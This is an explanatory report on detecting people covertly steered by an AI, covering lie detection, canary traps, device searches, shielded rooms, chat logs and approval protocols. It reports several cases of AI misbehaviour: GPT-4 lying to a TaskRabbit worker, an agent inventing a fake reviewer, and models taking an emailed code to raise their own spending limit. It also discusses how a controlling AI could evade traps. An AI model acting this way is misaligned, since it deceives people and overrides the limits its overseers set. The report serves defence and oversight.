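Researchers have tried to improve on these results by making lying more difficult. Liars usually prepare answers to obvious questions, so an interviewer can ask unexpected ones. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* describes an experiment with pairs of people who claimed to have had lunch together. They had prepared for the interview, but not for questions such as who arrived first or who sat closest to the door. Contradictions between partners' answers helped observers pick out the liars.

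Unexpected questions work less well for an interviewer who has to decide on the spot. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, had 60 students collect box files from across a university campus and another 60 pretend to have done so. Ten trained interviewers then questioned them. Unexpected questions about how the students had planned the task, or where things were in the rooms, did not raise the interviewers' accuracy above chance. People who read the transcripts afterwards benefited from the unexpected questions, especially those about places and times.

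A widely cited analysis puts the accuracy of such methods at 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. According to Parkhouse and Ormerod, critics found that the 71% combined results from statistical sorting of coded transcripts, which was right 78% of the time, with results from human judges, who were right only 62% of the time.

Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, conclude that none of these methods is ready for practical use. They cite calculations for one widely used way of scoring statements. A threshold that catches 95% of lies would also misclassify 75% of true statements as lies, and one that limits false alarms to 1% would catch fewer than 9% of lies. They recommend the simpler approach of letting the person give a free account, then introducing independent evidence late and gradually. An investigator might ask the adviser to describe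 the week before the recommendation on the bank, and only afterwards mention that a clerk remembers the adviser arguing the opposite on Tuesday. If the two accounts conflicted, at least one of them would be wrong, though perhaps only because someone had misremembered.

Rehearsal is the obvious defence against unexpected questions, and an AI is well suited to help. It could ask a knowing proxy hundreds of awkward questions the evening before an interview and keep track of every answer. It would have more trouble preparing the proxy for questions about experiences it had never heard about, such as what went wrong at a minister's fiftieth birthday party.

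### The polygraph

Security agencies also use the polygraph, which records breathing, blood pressure, heart rate and sweating while someone answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 57 studies, all of them about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. In these studies, examiners using the polygraph could distinguish lies from truth well above chance, but far from perfectly. Screening is harder because the examiner has to ask about a whole career instead of one incident.

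The council illustrated the problem with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a more accurate test than the research justified.

| How the examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| To limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 5% |

It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for screening federal employees, and that agencies should treat a failed test, at most, as a reason to investigate further. It also warned that trained spies might be able to beat the test and that passing it could create a false sense of security. Ben-Shakhar and Iacono (2019) reviewed the later research and found that these conclusions still held.

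Agencies still use the polygraph. NPR's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) reported that the FBI had begun testing employees suspected of talking to the press, although US law bars most private employers from testing their staff this way. Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* reported that investigators tested about 50 people on the military's Joint Staff in August 2026. Its author, who spent 27 years at the CIA, thinks the machine works mainly by prompting confessions, because people who are told that the chart shows something odd volunteer things they had meant to keep to themselves.

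Replacing the examiner with an AI that reads faces and voices has not made lie detection reliable. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in a CIA journal, cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to do worse in the field. Defense News' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) reports that, according to current research, AI analysis of speech, voices or faces has about a 50:50 chance of identifying a lie. The Pentagon's vetting agency, whose slides show work on such tools since 2019, says its current polygraph project includes neither facial nor vocal analysis.

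### When the proxy has nothing to hide

None of these methods would catch an unknowing proxy, because such a person isn't lying. An adviser who thinks the controller is an old party colleague would deny following an AI just as honestly as an adviser who has no controller, so the denial wouldn't help tell them apart.

The adviser may not notice that they have changed their mind. HSToday's *The Human-AI Cognitive Relationship* argues that when an AI gradually shapes people's beliefs, they can experience those beliefs as the product of their own reasoning. Its author sells a product for detecting such influence, but the experiments with slanted writing assistants support the point on a small scale, since most users missed the bias.

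The same honesty makes ordinary factual questions more useful, such as "Whom do you talk to about the bank?" and "When did you last see him in person?" A knowing proxy would leave the old colleague out of the answers, but an unknowing one has no reason to hide him, and one phone call to the real colleague might then settle the matter.

### A talk without devices

To test for live control, the minister could visit the adviser unannounced, suggest a walk with both phones left on the desk, and talk about the bank. An adviser who normally repeats an AI's words would have to speak without its help. The participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment did far worse without whispered hints, but an adviser who had worked on the bank for a month would have less trouble.

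The talk would mainly reveal scripted control. An adviser under tasked or advised control could have read the day's list at breakfast or consulted the AI the evening before, and would remember enough to sound normal. A hidden earpiece with its own radio link would still work unless someone found it.

A halting conversation has many innocent explanations. The adviser may be ill, upset or surprised, may think much better on paper, may be speaking a second language, or may have left behind the phone that runs their live captions. The fairest comparison is with earlier chance conversations, because most people sound less polished on a walk than in a memo. It would also help for the minister to have more than one such talk and to decide beforehand what would count as unusual.

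### Asking for reasons

The minister could also ask the adviser which option came second in a decision from a few months ago, what would have changed the adviser's mind, who disagreed, and what the adviser made of their argument. Someone who was given only a conclusion may know it well but not know how anyone reached it. An adviser under tasked control might explain clearly how they kept the largest creditor off the agenda but struggle to say why that mattered.

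The questions would often expose scripted or tasked control, including when the proxy doesn't know that the orders come from an AI. They would work much less well against advised control, because an adviser who asked an AI and then argued for its answer may understand the case thoroughly.

A poor answer is only weak evidence that someone is a proxy, because people forget, protect confidences and make sound judgements they can't put into words. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper that applies the methods used against human insiders to AI systems, Martin and Mercer (2025) point out that people's honest explanations of their decisions may not match what caused them. A fluent answer doesn't clear anyone either, since an AI can supply reasons along with its advice.

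A questioner would learn more by changing a fact, for example by asking the adviser whether they would still have rescued the bank if all its depositors had been foreign companies. The adviser then has to apply the reasoning to a case the AI may never have covered. The question also tests whether the adviser could have changed or rejected the AI's original advice, which separates ordinary guidance from control.

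### A period without AI

An office could stop using AI for a while and compare the decisions made with and without it. If everyone stopped on the same day, the effects of a crisis that week might be mistaken for the effects of losing the AI. It would be better for half the staff to stop for the first month and the other half for the second.

The comparison needs many decisions. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for a single run of decisions, that an AI guides a share f of them and moves each one by d standard deviations. Comparing n decisions made with AI and n made without it gives a signal of

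f·d·√(n/2)

The 2 appears because luck affects both sets of decisions. If d is 0.5, reaching a signal of 3 takes 72 decisions in each period when the AI guides every decision, and 7,200 when it guides one in ten.

Scripted and tasked control would probably be noticed first, perhaps without any statistics, because the proxy would run out of words or tasks. Advised control could easily escape detection. If the AI made one suggestion a month, a two-week break would miss it about half the time, and a controller that knew about the break could wait for it to end. The proxy's opinions might also keep leaning the same way during the break, since an AI's persuasion can take weeks to wear off.

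The adviser, if an unknowing proxy, might honestly give up every chatbot and still read messages from the supposed party colleague. The office's rules would have to cover all unverified contacts as well as AI, which is a lot to ask.

Slower or clumsier work during the break would show only that someone relies on AI, as many employees now do. It would be stronger evidence of AI control if the adviser's recommendations stopped favouring the bank's largest creditor, though new information about the bank could also explain the change.

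### A canary trap with three suspects

A canary trap is a way to check whether someone is passing information to the controller. Suppose someone close to the minister seems to be leaking details of the rescue plan that only three people know. The minister privately gives each of the three a different figure for how much of its money the largest creditor would recover.

| Person | Figure given |
|---|---|
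| Adviser | 61% |
| Press secretary | 64% |
| Deputy minister | 67% |

Two weeks later, the creditor's lawyers circulate a plan that assumes 61%, which points to the adviser.

The trap can work at any degree of control, even if the proxy doesn't realize they are being used. An adviser who talks through the week with a friendly AI would pass on the figure without suspecting anything. But the controller has to learn the figure from the proxy and then reveal it somewhere, so the trap would miss a controller that only sends advice or never acts on what it hears. If an AI controls several people, the figure might appear somewhere unexpected, such as in a memo from an official in another ministry who has never met the adviser.

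The adviser could still be innocent. They may have mentioned the figure to the deputy over lunch, or somebody may have read their mail. The lawyers may also have guessed. If they were equally likely to guess any of the three figures, the chance that k rounds with new details would all point to the same person is

(1/3)^(k − 1)

This is 1 in 9 after three rounds and 1 in 81 after five. A figure such as 61.3% would rule out guessing more quickly.

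The method extends in principle to large groups. With three versions in each round, k rounds can tell 3^k people apart, so two rounds are enough for nine people and nine rounds for more than 19,000. But colleagues compare notes, and the information would have to surface in every round.

A controller that controlled two of the three suspects could also compare their figures. If it saw both 61% and 64%, it would recognise the trap and could stay silent, or use the press secretary's figure to protect the adviser. An AI could check thousands of documents for such differences far more easily than a human spymaster. The trap is therefore most promising against a controller with a single proxy. It also requires the minister to mislead honest colleagues, and a false figure about a failing bank could do damage if it reached investors. Varying a harmless detail, such as the order of items on an agenda,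 would be safer.

Investigators have long used canary traps against human leakers, but there seems to be no published trial of any of these four tests on people an AI was steering.

### How intelligence services check a source

Intelligence services have long had to ask whether a source is working for someone else. A volunteer may be a fabricator who invents secrets for money, or a "dangle", someone a rival service has sent to be recruited. Officers test a source's reliability over time and compare the source's reports with other information.

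Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, expects AI to make fabrication easier. A source could give a language model their own past reports and the names of colleagues, and have it write plausible new reports before each meeting. Mulligan suggests using AI-controlled drones to check that sources work where they say they do and meet the people they claim to meet. Mulligan also suggests having an AI hold the first conversation with people who walk in offering secrets. The article covers what officers should do, but Mulligan does not consider sources run by an AI.

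The minister's office could use the basic method by recording the adviser's factual claims and later checking whether they were true. This would expose an adviser who passed on claims an AI had made up, but not a controller that supplied accurate facts for years and steered the minister by choosing which ones to mention.

Mulligan also argues that people should trust a message more when they receive it face to face, since software can fake a call or a video. That helps against deepfakes but not against a human proxy. Another of Mulligan's ideas is more useful against proxies. An argument's force comes partly from its truth and partly from the speaker's skill, so as AI makes skilful persuasion easier, a compelling argument should change a listener's mind less. The minister might read a plain list of the facts from someone else before hearing the adviser argue the case.

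### Workplace rules

Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into checks before an organisation trusts someone, such as vetting, and measures afterwards, such as monitoring and confidential reporting by colleagues. Governance and workplace culture support both. Most known insiders turned harmful only after joining, so vetting the adviser twenty years ago would reveal little about an AI they began using last spring. The two categories of insiders who do harm unwittingly and insiders directed by an outsider also appear in Martin and Mercer's account, and an unknowing proxy belongs to both. Martin and Mercer consider the research on insider risk flimsy, even for human insiders.

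Many security agencies already make staff report certain foreign contacts. Extending this rule to contact with AI would work well for unknowing proxies, who have no reason to hide it. In 2023, Scientific American's *Chatbot Honeypot* warned that people with access to secrets might confide in AI companions, and found no counterintelligence guidance for chatbot users. Its author created a companion called Jed, which asked that same morning what the author did for a living.

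If employees had to report every chatbot conversation, the security office would get more reports than it could handle, because so many of them use one every day. A narrower rule could require employees to report any AI, or any online acquaintance nobody has met in person, that asks about confidential work, urges a particular official action or suggests keeping the relationship secret. Proxies who know they work for an AI would ignore the rule, but breaking it would at least give the employer clear grounds to act.

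Two-person approval limits the damage even if nobody identifies the proxy. If each of two officials would wrongly approve a harmful plan 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both would approve it 1% of the time. If both ask the same chatbot, the figure could be close to 10%. The second official therefore needs separate advice and the original papers, as well as the adviser's memo. The first official also needs to confirm that the second is a real person, since the agent that attacked myNetwork invented an engineer who claimed to have reviewed its code.

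People who start to suspect that they have been following an AI need a safe way to say so. Alterman's relative risked only embarrassment, but the adviser could lose a career. An employer could promise to respond to early disclosure with help and a review of the affected decisions, and to dismiss only people who knowingly did harm. The National Research Council attributes much of the polygraph's usefulness to admissions from people who believe it works. A credible promise of fair treatment might prompt some of the same admissions without a polygraph.

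Organisations have used contact reporting, second approvals and confidential channels against fraud and human spies for decades, but there is no evidence yet that these measures work against AI influence. HSToday's proposals are also untested. They include opt-in "guardian" systems for vulnerable people and reviewing AI chat histories when assessing possible threats.

### How suspicion harms innocent people

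The most serious objection to searching for proxies is that it would hurt many innocent people, some more than others, and might find nobody. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence. People around the world also believe that liars look away and act nervous, according to Levine (2018). An autistic colleague who avoids eye contact, or someone searching for a word in a second language, can therefore look like a liar while telling the truth.

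Being under suspicion can make honest people seem dishonest. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers who were strongly motivated to be believed looked less honest on silent video, whether or not they were lying. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react to a polygraph as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already think they are guilty. Defense News reports a US Justice Department warning that emotion-reading software can discriminate against capable workers with intellectual or developmental disabilities.

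Some of these people also have especially good reasons to use AI. A dyslexic official may draft every memo with it, and a deaf official may follow meetings through live captions. A conversation without devices or a month without AI would deprive them of tools they need for their jobs, and their resulting difficulty would count as a warning sign.

The idea of secretly controlled people can also feed delusions. Psychiatrists have long seen patients who believe that an impostor has replaced a relative or that an outside force directs someone's actions. The possibility of being a proxy without knowing it fits such beliefs well, because the person's sincere denial seems to confirm them. A controller could encourage these delusions to isolate its proxy or to discredit an honest colleague who had begun asking questions. Gemini allegedly turned Jonathan Gavalas against his father in a similar way.

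This is a strong reason to start an investigation from a specific event, such as a leaked figure, and never from a feeling that someone has changed. Investigators should also state in advance what result would clear the person. Someone who becomes convinced that a friend or relative is under AI control, and can't think of anything that would change their mind, should talk to a doctor or another person they trust before acting on that belief.

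### Checking decisions instead of people

An organisation can avoid many of these harms by checking important decisions instead of scrutinising people's manner. Before the minister rescues the bank, a second official could work from the original papers, without the adviser's memo or usual AI. If the two recommendations differ, the minister asks both officials to explain why. The office does this for every decision above a certain size, so nobody is being accused, and a deaf official can keep the captions on. If the office also wants to know which AI tools contributed, staff can name them without explaining why they need them.

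The check covers both knowing and unknowing proxies, and it may also catch bribery and honest mistakes. It takes time, which is scarce when a bank is about to fail. It would miss a controller that spread its influence over many small decisions, or one that had altered the papers both officials relied on. It also wouldn't show whether the adviser was a proxy, so a proxy could keep making recommendations.

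## Detection through device searches, shielded rooms and records

An investigator can also look for the channel the AI uses to give orders, such as an earpiece or a second phone, or for saved conversations with it. An unexplained earpiece is much stronger evidence than a nervous manner or an unusual memo. A phone full of chatbot conversations is weaker evidence, because many innocent people have one.

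### How the detectors work

A metal detector produces a changing magnetic field, which creates small electric currents in nearby metal, and senses the field from those currents. It finds phones easily, but it also finds keys and belt buckles, so operators usually set it to ignore very small objects. A detector might have missed the earpiece in Corti's experiments, but it probably would have found the radio receiver in the shadower's pocket.

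A radio scanner picks up transmissions, such as Bluetooth or a phone's contact with its network. It misses devices that are switched off and usually those that only receive. It could also have missed the last link in Corti's set-up, where a wire loop sent the signal to the earpiece through a short-range magnetic field. In an office, the scanner also picks up everyone else's phones.

A non-linear detector sends out a radio signal and picks up any signal returned at two or three times the original frequency. The semiconductors in electronic chips return such signals even when a device is off, but rusty metal joints can too. A thermal camera detects the heat of a running device but misses one that is off or under thick clothing. Nair (2025), in *FIDE World Cup 2025*, reports that officials at the chess World Cup in Goa used thermal, radio and non-linear equipment, because each makes up for some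 of the others' weaknesses.

None of these detectors can show what a device is for. A hearing aid, for example, contains a chip, a speaker and often a Bluetooth receiver, much like a covert earpiece.

### Searches at chess tournaments

Chess organisers publish unusually detailed rules for detecting players who secretly receive help. FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) set three levels of protection. For the highest level, which covers world championships and events with prize funds above €100,000, it recommends about one fair play specialist for every 50 players. The lowest level requires at least one measure from a list that includes metal detectors, magnets and Bluetooth scanners.

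Under *Fair Play Measures World Amateur 2025* (2025), officials scan every player before every round, and again if the player leaves the room before the start. A scan usually takes no more than 30 seconds. At that speed, one officer could scan 25 people before a cabinet meeting in under 13 minutes. Scanning 10,000 staff every morning would take about 83 hours of work and, at one specialist for every 50 people, require a team of 200. Routine searches are therefore realistic for a few sensitive rooms but not for a whole organisation.

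Officials can also check people during an event. FIDE (2024) allowed random scans during play at the 2024 Chess Olympiad, and players who refused could forfeit the game. At least two officials had to be present for a more thorough private check, and the player could ask for a witness. The European Chess Union's *European Anti-cheating rules* let players with a medical objection to the walk-through gate choose a hand-held detector instead. An employer would need to offer similar protections, and could lend a deaf official captioning equipment that its own staff had checked.

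Officials also watch players' behavior as well as using technology. The chief fair play officer in Goa, M. S. Gopakumar, led a team of nine who counted players' trips to the toilet and watched how they sat. Gopakumar told Nair that the cheats he had caught in India gave themselves away by their posture. But posture is as unreliable a sign of guilt as nervousness, so it can at most justify a scan.

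Organisers also restrict what a helper outside can see. Many tournaments broadcast the moves 15 minutes late. If each player spends about three minutes on a move, the helper sees each position about five moves late. ChessBase's *Revisited* explains that the delay hampers cheats even if their receiver gets past a metal detector, because their accomplices still have to learn the moves. For the same reason, officials in Goa let spectators bring phones into the hall only during the first half hour or so.

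A minister could use this idea by revealing the options for the failing bank only once the meeting starts. A controller that couldn't hear the discussion would then have to guess what the adviser needed. This wouldn't help if the controller already knew the likely options, and a banking crisis usually has only a few.

Officials at the 2026 Candidates chess tournament scanned players before and after games. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the players, called the precautions "complete nonsense", according to The Straits Times' *Chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura criticises FIDE’s anti-cheating measures at Candidates tournament* (2026). FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, replied that most players supported tight measures, and that the extra ones controlled and intercepted signals without further searches. Nakamura argues in The Indian Express' *‘Are we Mossad agents in Iran?’* (2026) that nobody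 could cheat at such an event without inside help. In a ministry, inside help is a serious possibility, because the person running the scanner could be another proxy.

Nobody knows how many devices these searches miss. Firstpost reported that an organiser of a Paris chess event that used metal scanners and signal detectors admitted it could never guarantee to catch everything. Organisers could estimate the share they miss by sending in volunteers with hidden earpieces and counting how many get through.

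The visible part of such a device can be very small. In 2021, police in the Indian state of Rajasthan found sandals with phones built into the soles, which people planned to use to cheat in a teaching exam. The phone passed a helper's voice to a tiny receiver in the candidate's ear. Someone checking candidates' ears could easily have missed the receiver, but a scan of their shoes would probably have found the phone.

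### Shielded rooms and jammers

A shielded room, or Faraday cage, has a continuous layer of metal in its walls, floor, ceiling and door. A radio wave that reaches the metal moves electric charges in it, and these reflect or absorb most of the wave. Engineers measure the loss in decibels. If the shielding provides A decibels, the share of a signal's power that gets through is

10^(−A/10)

Shielding of 30 decibels lets through a thousandth of a signal's power, and 60 decibels lets through a millionth. Thirty may not be enough, because a signal near a phone mast can be a million times stronger than the weakest one a phone can use. Bluetooth waves are about 12 centimetres long, and a slot only half that length, such as a badly sealed door edge, can let a good deal of the signal through. Power and network cables can also carry signals in unless engineers fit filters.

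Unlike a shielded room, a jammer transmits noise that drowns out other signals. In the United States, federal law bans private organisations and local police from using jammers, partly because they could block emergency calls. Britain also bans deliberate interference, with exceptions such as prisons. Shielding transmits nothing, so these bans do not normally prevent an office from building a shielded room, but people inside still need a way to call for help.

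Governments rely heavily on keeping devices out of rooms used for secret discussions. Staff at American intelligence agencies leave their phones and smart watches outside sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs, and need approval to bring in medical devices with radios. The walls mainly stop people outside from overhearing, and agencies add radio shielding where they judge the risk high enough.

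### What a shielded room cannot stop

Shielding blocks signals that cross the wall, but a phone in the adviser's pocket can still transmit to an earpiece a metre away. If a small AI model runs on the phone, the adviser doesn't need an outside connection. Chen and colleagues' whispering assistant already works without one. A small model contains less knowledge than the largest ones, but the adviser could load the bank's accounts onto the phone beforehand.

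Shielding also has no effect on instructions that the adviser memorised the evening before, which a talk without devices would miss too.

| Channel | Device search | Shielded room |
|---|---|---|
| Earpiece linked to an AI outside | May find it | Cuts the link |
| AI model on a hidden phone | Likely to find it | No effect |
| AI model on an approved device, such as smart glasses | Officials may let it through | No effect |
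| Instructions learned beforehand | Nothing to find | No effect |

An adviser who performs normally in a shielded room after a thorough search probably does not need live help, but this is little evidence against tasked or advised control. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of an organisation's 10,000 staff are proxies and two of them need live help. If everyone takes the test and it exposes both, someone who passes still has a 0.08% chance of being a proxy, down from 0.1% before the test.

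A shielded room is still useful for a meeting where the details matter. The controller can't hear what the minister says or change its instructions when someone raises an unexpected point, so the adviser has to improvise. But the adviser can report back and get new instructions as soon as they walk out, so the minister would have to decide before anyone left.

### Chat logs, payments and phones

Instructions that the adviser learned beforehand may have left a record. Chatbot companies usually keep users' conversations for some time, and courts can order the companies to produce them. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a federal judge confirmed in January 2026 that the company had to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

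An investigator can use a chat log, but not a memo, to tell who had an idea first. If the adviser wrote on Monday that the bank should be rescued and asked for help with the wording, the chatbot was a tool. If the adviser had no opinion until the chatbot proposed a rescue, and then repeated the chatbot's argument to the minister on Thursday, this looks more like advised control. With enough such decisions, an investigator could also calculate the transfer entropy between the AI's advice and the adviser's positions.

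The adviser may have deleted the conversation, used a second account or borrowed a relative's phone. Even a complete log might not show whether someone had tuned the chatbot to favour a creditor, because the user's copy may omit the chatbot's hidden instructions. If the controller is an AI inside the company that keeps the logs, it might be able to alter them. Investigators would be safer with a copy that the AI never had permission to change.

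Payment records would help most against hired proxies, as they did against Idena's operators. An adviser who follows an AI out of trust is not paid, so the only trace in their bank records might be a chatbot subscription.

A forensic examination of a phone can recover messages, a list of installed apps and a record of devices it has connected to, such as an earpiece. Prosecutors obtained a detailed record of the arson plot by Dylan Earl's crew this way. Investigators need the right phone and the legal right to search it. Disappearing messages may leave little to recover, but the times of contact can still be useful. For example, it would be worth investigating why the same unknown account messaged someone before every important meeting.

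### A flag is not an intervention

AI companies also run automated systems that look for dangerous conversations, but a lawsuit over a stalker shows how little may follow when a system finds one. According to the complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a 53-year-old entrepreneur came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had cured sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. He used ChatGPT to write dozens of pseudo-psychological reports about his former girlfriend, the plaintiff, including one that scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%, and sent them to people she knew.

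According to the complaint, OpenAI's system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it. Within about two days, a human reviewer decided this was a mistake, and OpenAI restored the account. According to a later court filing, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), OpenAI first upheld the ban on appeal, then reversed itself the next day and apologised. The plaintiff reported him to OpenAI in November. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats.

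These are the plaintiff's allegations, and she had not seen his chat logs when she sued. Her complaint relied on what he had sent her and on emails to OpenAI that he had copied to her. Futurism (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was reviewing her filing and had suspended the relevant accounts.

A judge ordered OpenAI on 13 April to keep the account locked until 6 May and to give the chat logs to the plaintiff's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, pointed out that the man was not a party to the case and so could not argue for his right to free speech. It also asked whether a court could cut off someone's Gmail in the same way.

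Reviewers can judge what they find to be more or less dangerous than it is. The complaint says one of the man's conversations was titled "Fetal suffocation calculation", which sounds like a plan for violence. Eugene Volokh, who writes the blog, guessed from other court documents that it referred to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women deprives the foetus of oxygen. Another title, "Violence list expansion", is harder to explain innocently.

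The man openly sent out ChatGPT's reports as an AI's analysis, so he was not a covert proxy. But if the complaint is right, a company can detect a dangerous user, stop him and then let him back in. The Gavalas complaint also describes flags that did not lead to any restriction. A proxy's conversations would be harder to flag, because advice about a failing bank contains no threats or mentions of weapons.

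### Warning signs in an AI's own behaviour

Investigators could instead start with the AI and look for signs that it is seeking human helpers. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies developed to warn of attacks. Their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI:

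- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that it learned wrongly in training
- gradual drift away from its intended behaviour

The report classes recruiting people through manipulation as a form of acquiring resources, and suggests looking for unusual requests to other software or for permission, unexpected network connections, and data leaving the system. These traces would have helped detect the agent that attacked myNetwork, because it had to open accounts and upload code. They would be much less useful against a chatbot that wins over the minister's adviser, because its only activity would be the conversation it was built to have.

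An AI's recorded reasoning may reveal more. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a test of GPT-4 before its release in 2023, in which the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle, unknowingly acting as the AI's proxy for a few minutes. The testers knew that the excuse was a deliberate lie because they could read the model's reasoning, which the worker could not see.

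The report also proposes warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when control has broken down and corrections no longer work. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. Because the lower levels mainly measure how widespread a behaviour is, a single proxy working beside a finance minister might count as an isolated incident, even if the proxy decided whether a bank survived. Signs of strategic concealment belong to level 4, but a well-hidden proxy would show few of them.

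### Private chats and private models

Searching everyone's chats for signs of AI control would expose an enormous amount of private information, such as illnesses, affairs and debts, and most of what reviewers read would have nothing to do with proxies. In September 2026, two OpenAI users brought a proposed class action alleging that outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

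Having an AI read the conversations first, as Anthropic did for its study of Claude's users, reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and its detector wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000, people would still have to review 10,000 innocent conversations daily. A less intrusive approach would be to wait for a specific event and then ask a court for the adviser's conversations about the bank from that week.

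Neither approach works if no company holds the conversations. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy privately. An adviser who runs such a model on a home computer leaves no log with an AI provider, and can turn off logging on the computer too. A controller could also run its own copy on a rented server. The rental company would have billing records and might see how busy the server was, but not necessarily what the model was writing.

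Private models also have legitimate uses, such as letting a hospital process patient records without sending them elsewhere. Finding one on the adviser's computer would therefore prove very little without a record of its output.

### Proving that a person approved

A service could ask people to prove that they are human instead of searching for an AI. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that lets its holder show a website that they are human without revealing their identity. An issuer, such as a government office, gives each person at most one. The holder's device uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites can't combine their records to track someone.

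The scheme assumes that an AI cannot pass as a person offline and cannot break the best cryptography. The second assumption dates from 2024 and is no longer safe, so any such system would need a way to replace its cryptography quickly.

A credential could have stopped the agent that invented Lena Brandt, because neither of its two supposed people existed. It would not stop the adviser, who is a real person with a genuine credential. It could also make human proxies more valuable, since an AI shut out of a website would need someone who could get in. The AI could pay for the use of a credential, as Idena's operators paid for accounts.

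*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that tries to prove that a person approved a particular action. The paper begins with an experiment that shows why an ordinary approval code may not be enough. The researchers gave ten AI models access to a user's email and to a digital wallet with a daily spending limit of one cent, then asked them to pay three invoices of one cent each. Raising the limit required a code that the wallet company emailed to the user. Nine of the models took the code from the inbox and raised their own limit in at least one of 20 runs. The tenth, Claude Opus 5.5, never tried to raise the limit. It paid what it could and told the user about the remaining invoices.

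"Inalienable Human-in-the-Loop" assumes that an AI agent fully controls the person's computer, and proves that no approval system can be secure if every message between the person and the service passes through that computer. The agent sees everything the person receives, so it can work out what an approval would look like and send one itself.

The solution needs a separate device that the agent can neither control nor imitate. In their prototype, Countersign, this is a phone:

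1. The phone creates a secret key in protected hardware, and a check backed by Apple or Google shows the service that the key is genuine.
2. When the agent requests an action, the phone displays the exact message.
3. The person approves it with a button or a biometric check, such as a fingerprint.
4. The phone signs the message with its key, and the service acts only if the signature is valid.

A stronger version also covers people who want an agent to approve things for them. They can't give the agent the key, because the key never leaves the phone. Breckenridge and colleagues do not try to prevent someone from handing the phone to another person, and they don't address whether whoever approves a request thinks about it or approves everything without reading it.

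An adviser could follow every step of this design while acting as a proxy. Suppose that at breakfast the AI recommends an emergency payment to the bank, and at nine the adviser reads the request carefully and approves it. The signature would correctly show that a human saw and approved the payment, but not that the AI had suggested it. Investigators would have a reliable time and an exact text to compare with the adviser's chat logs, if they had those logs.
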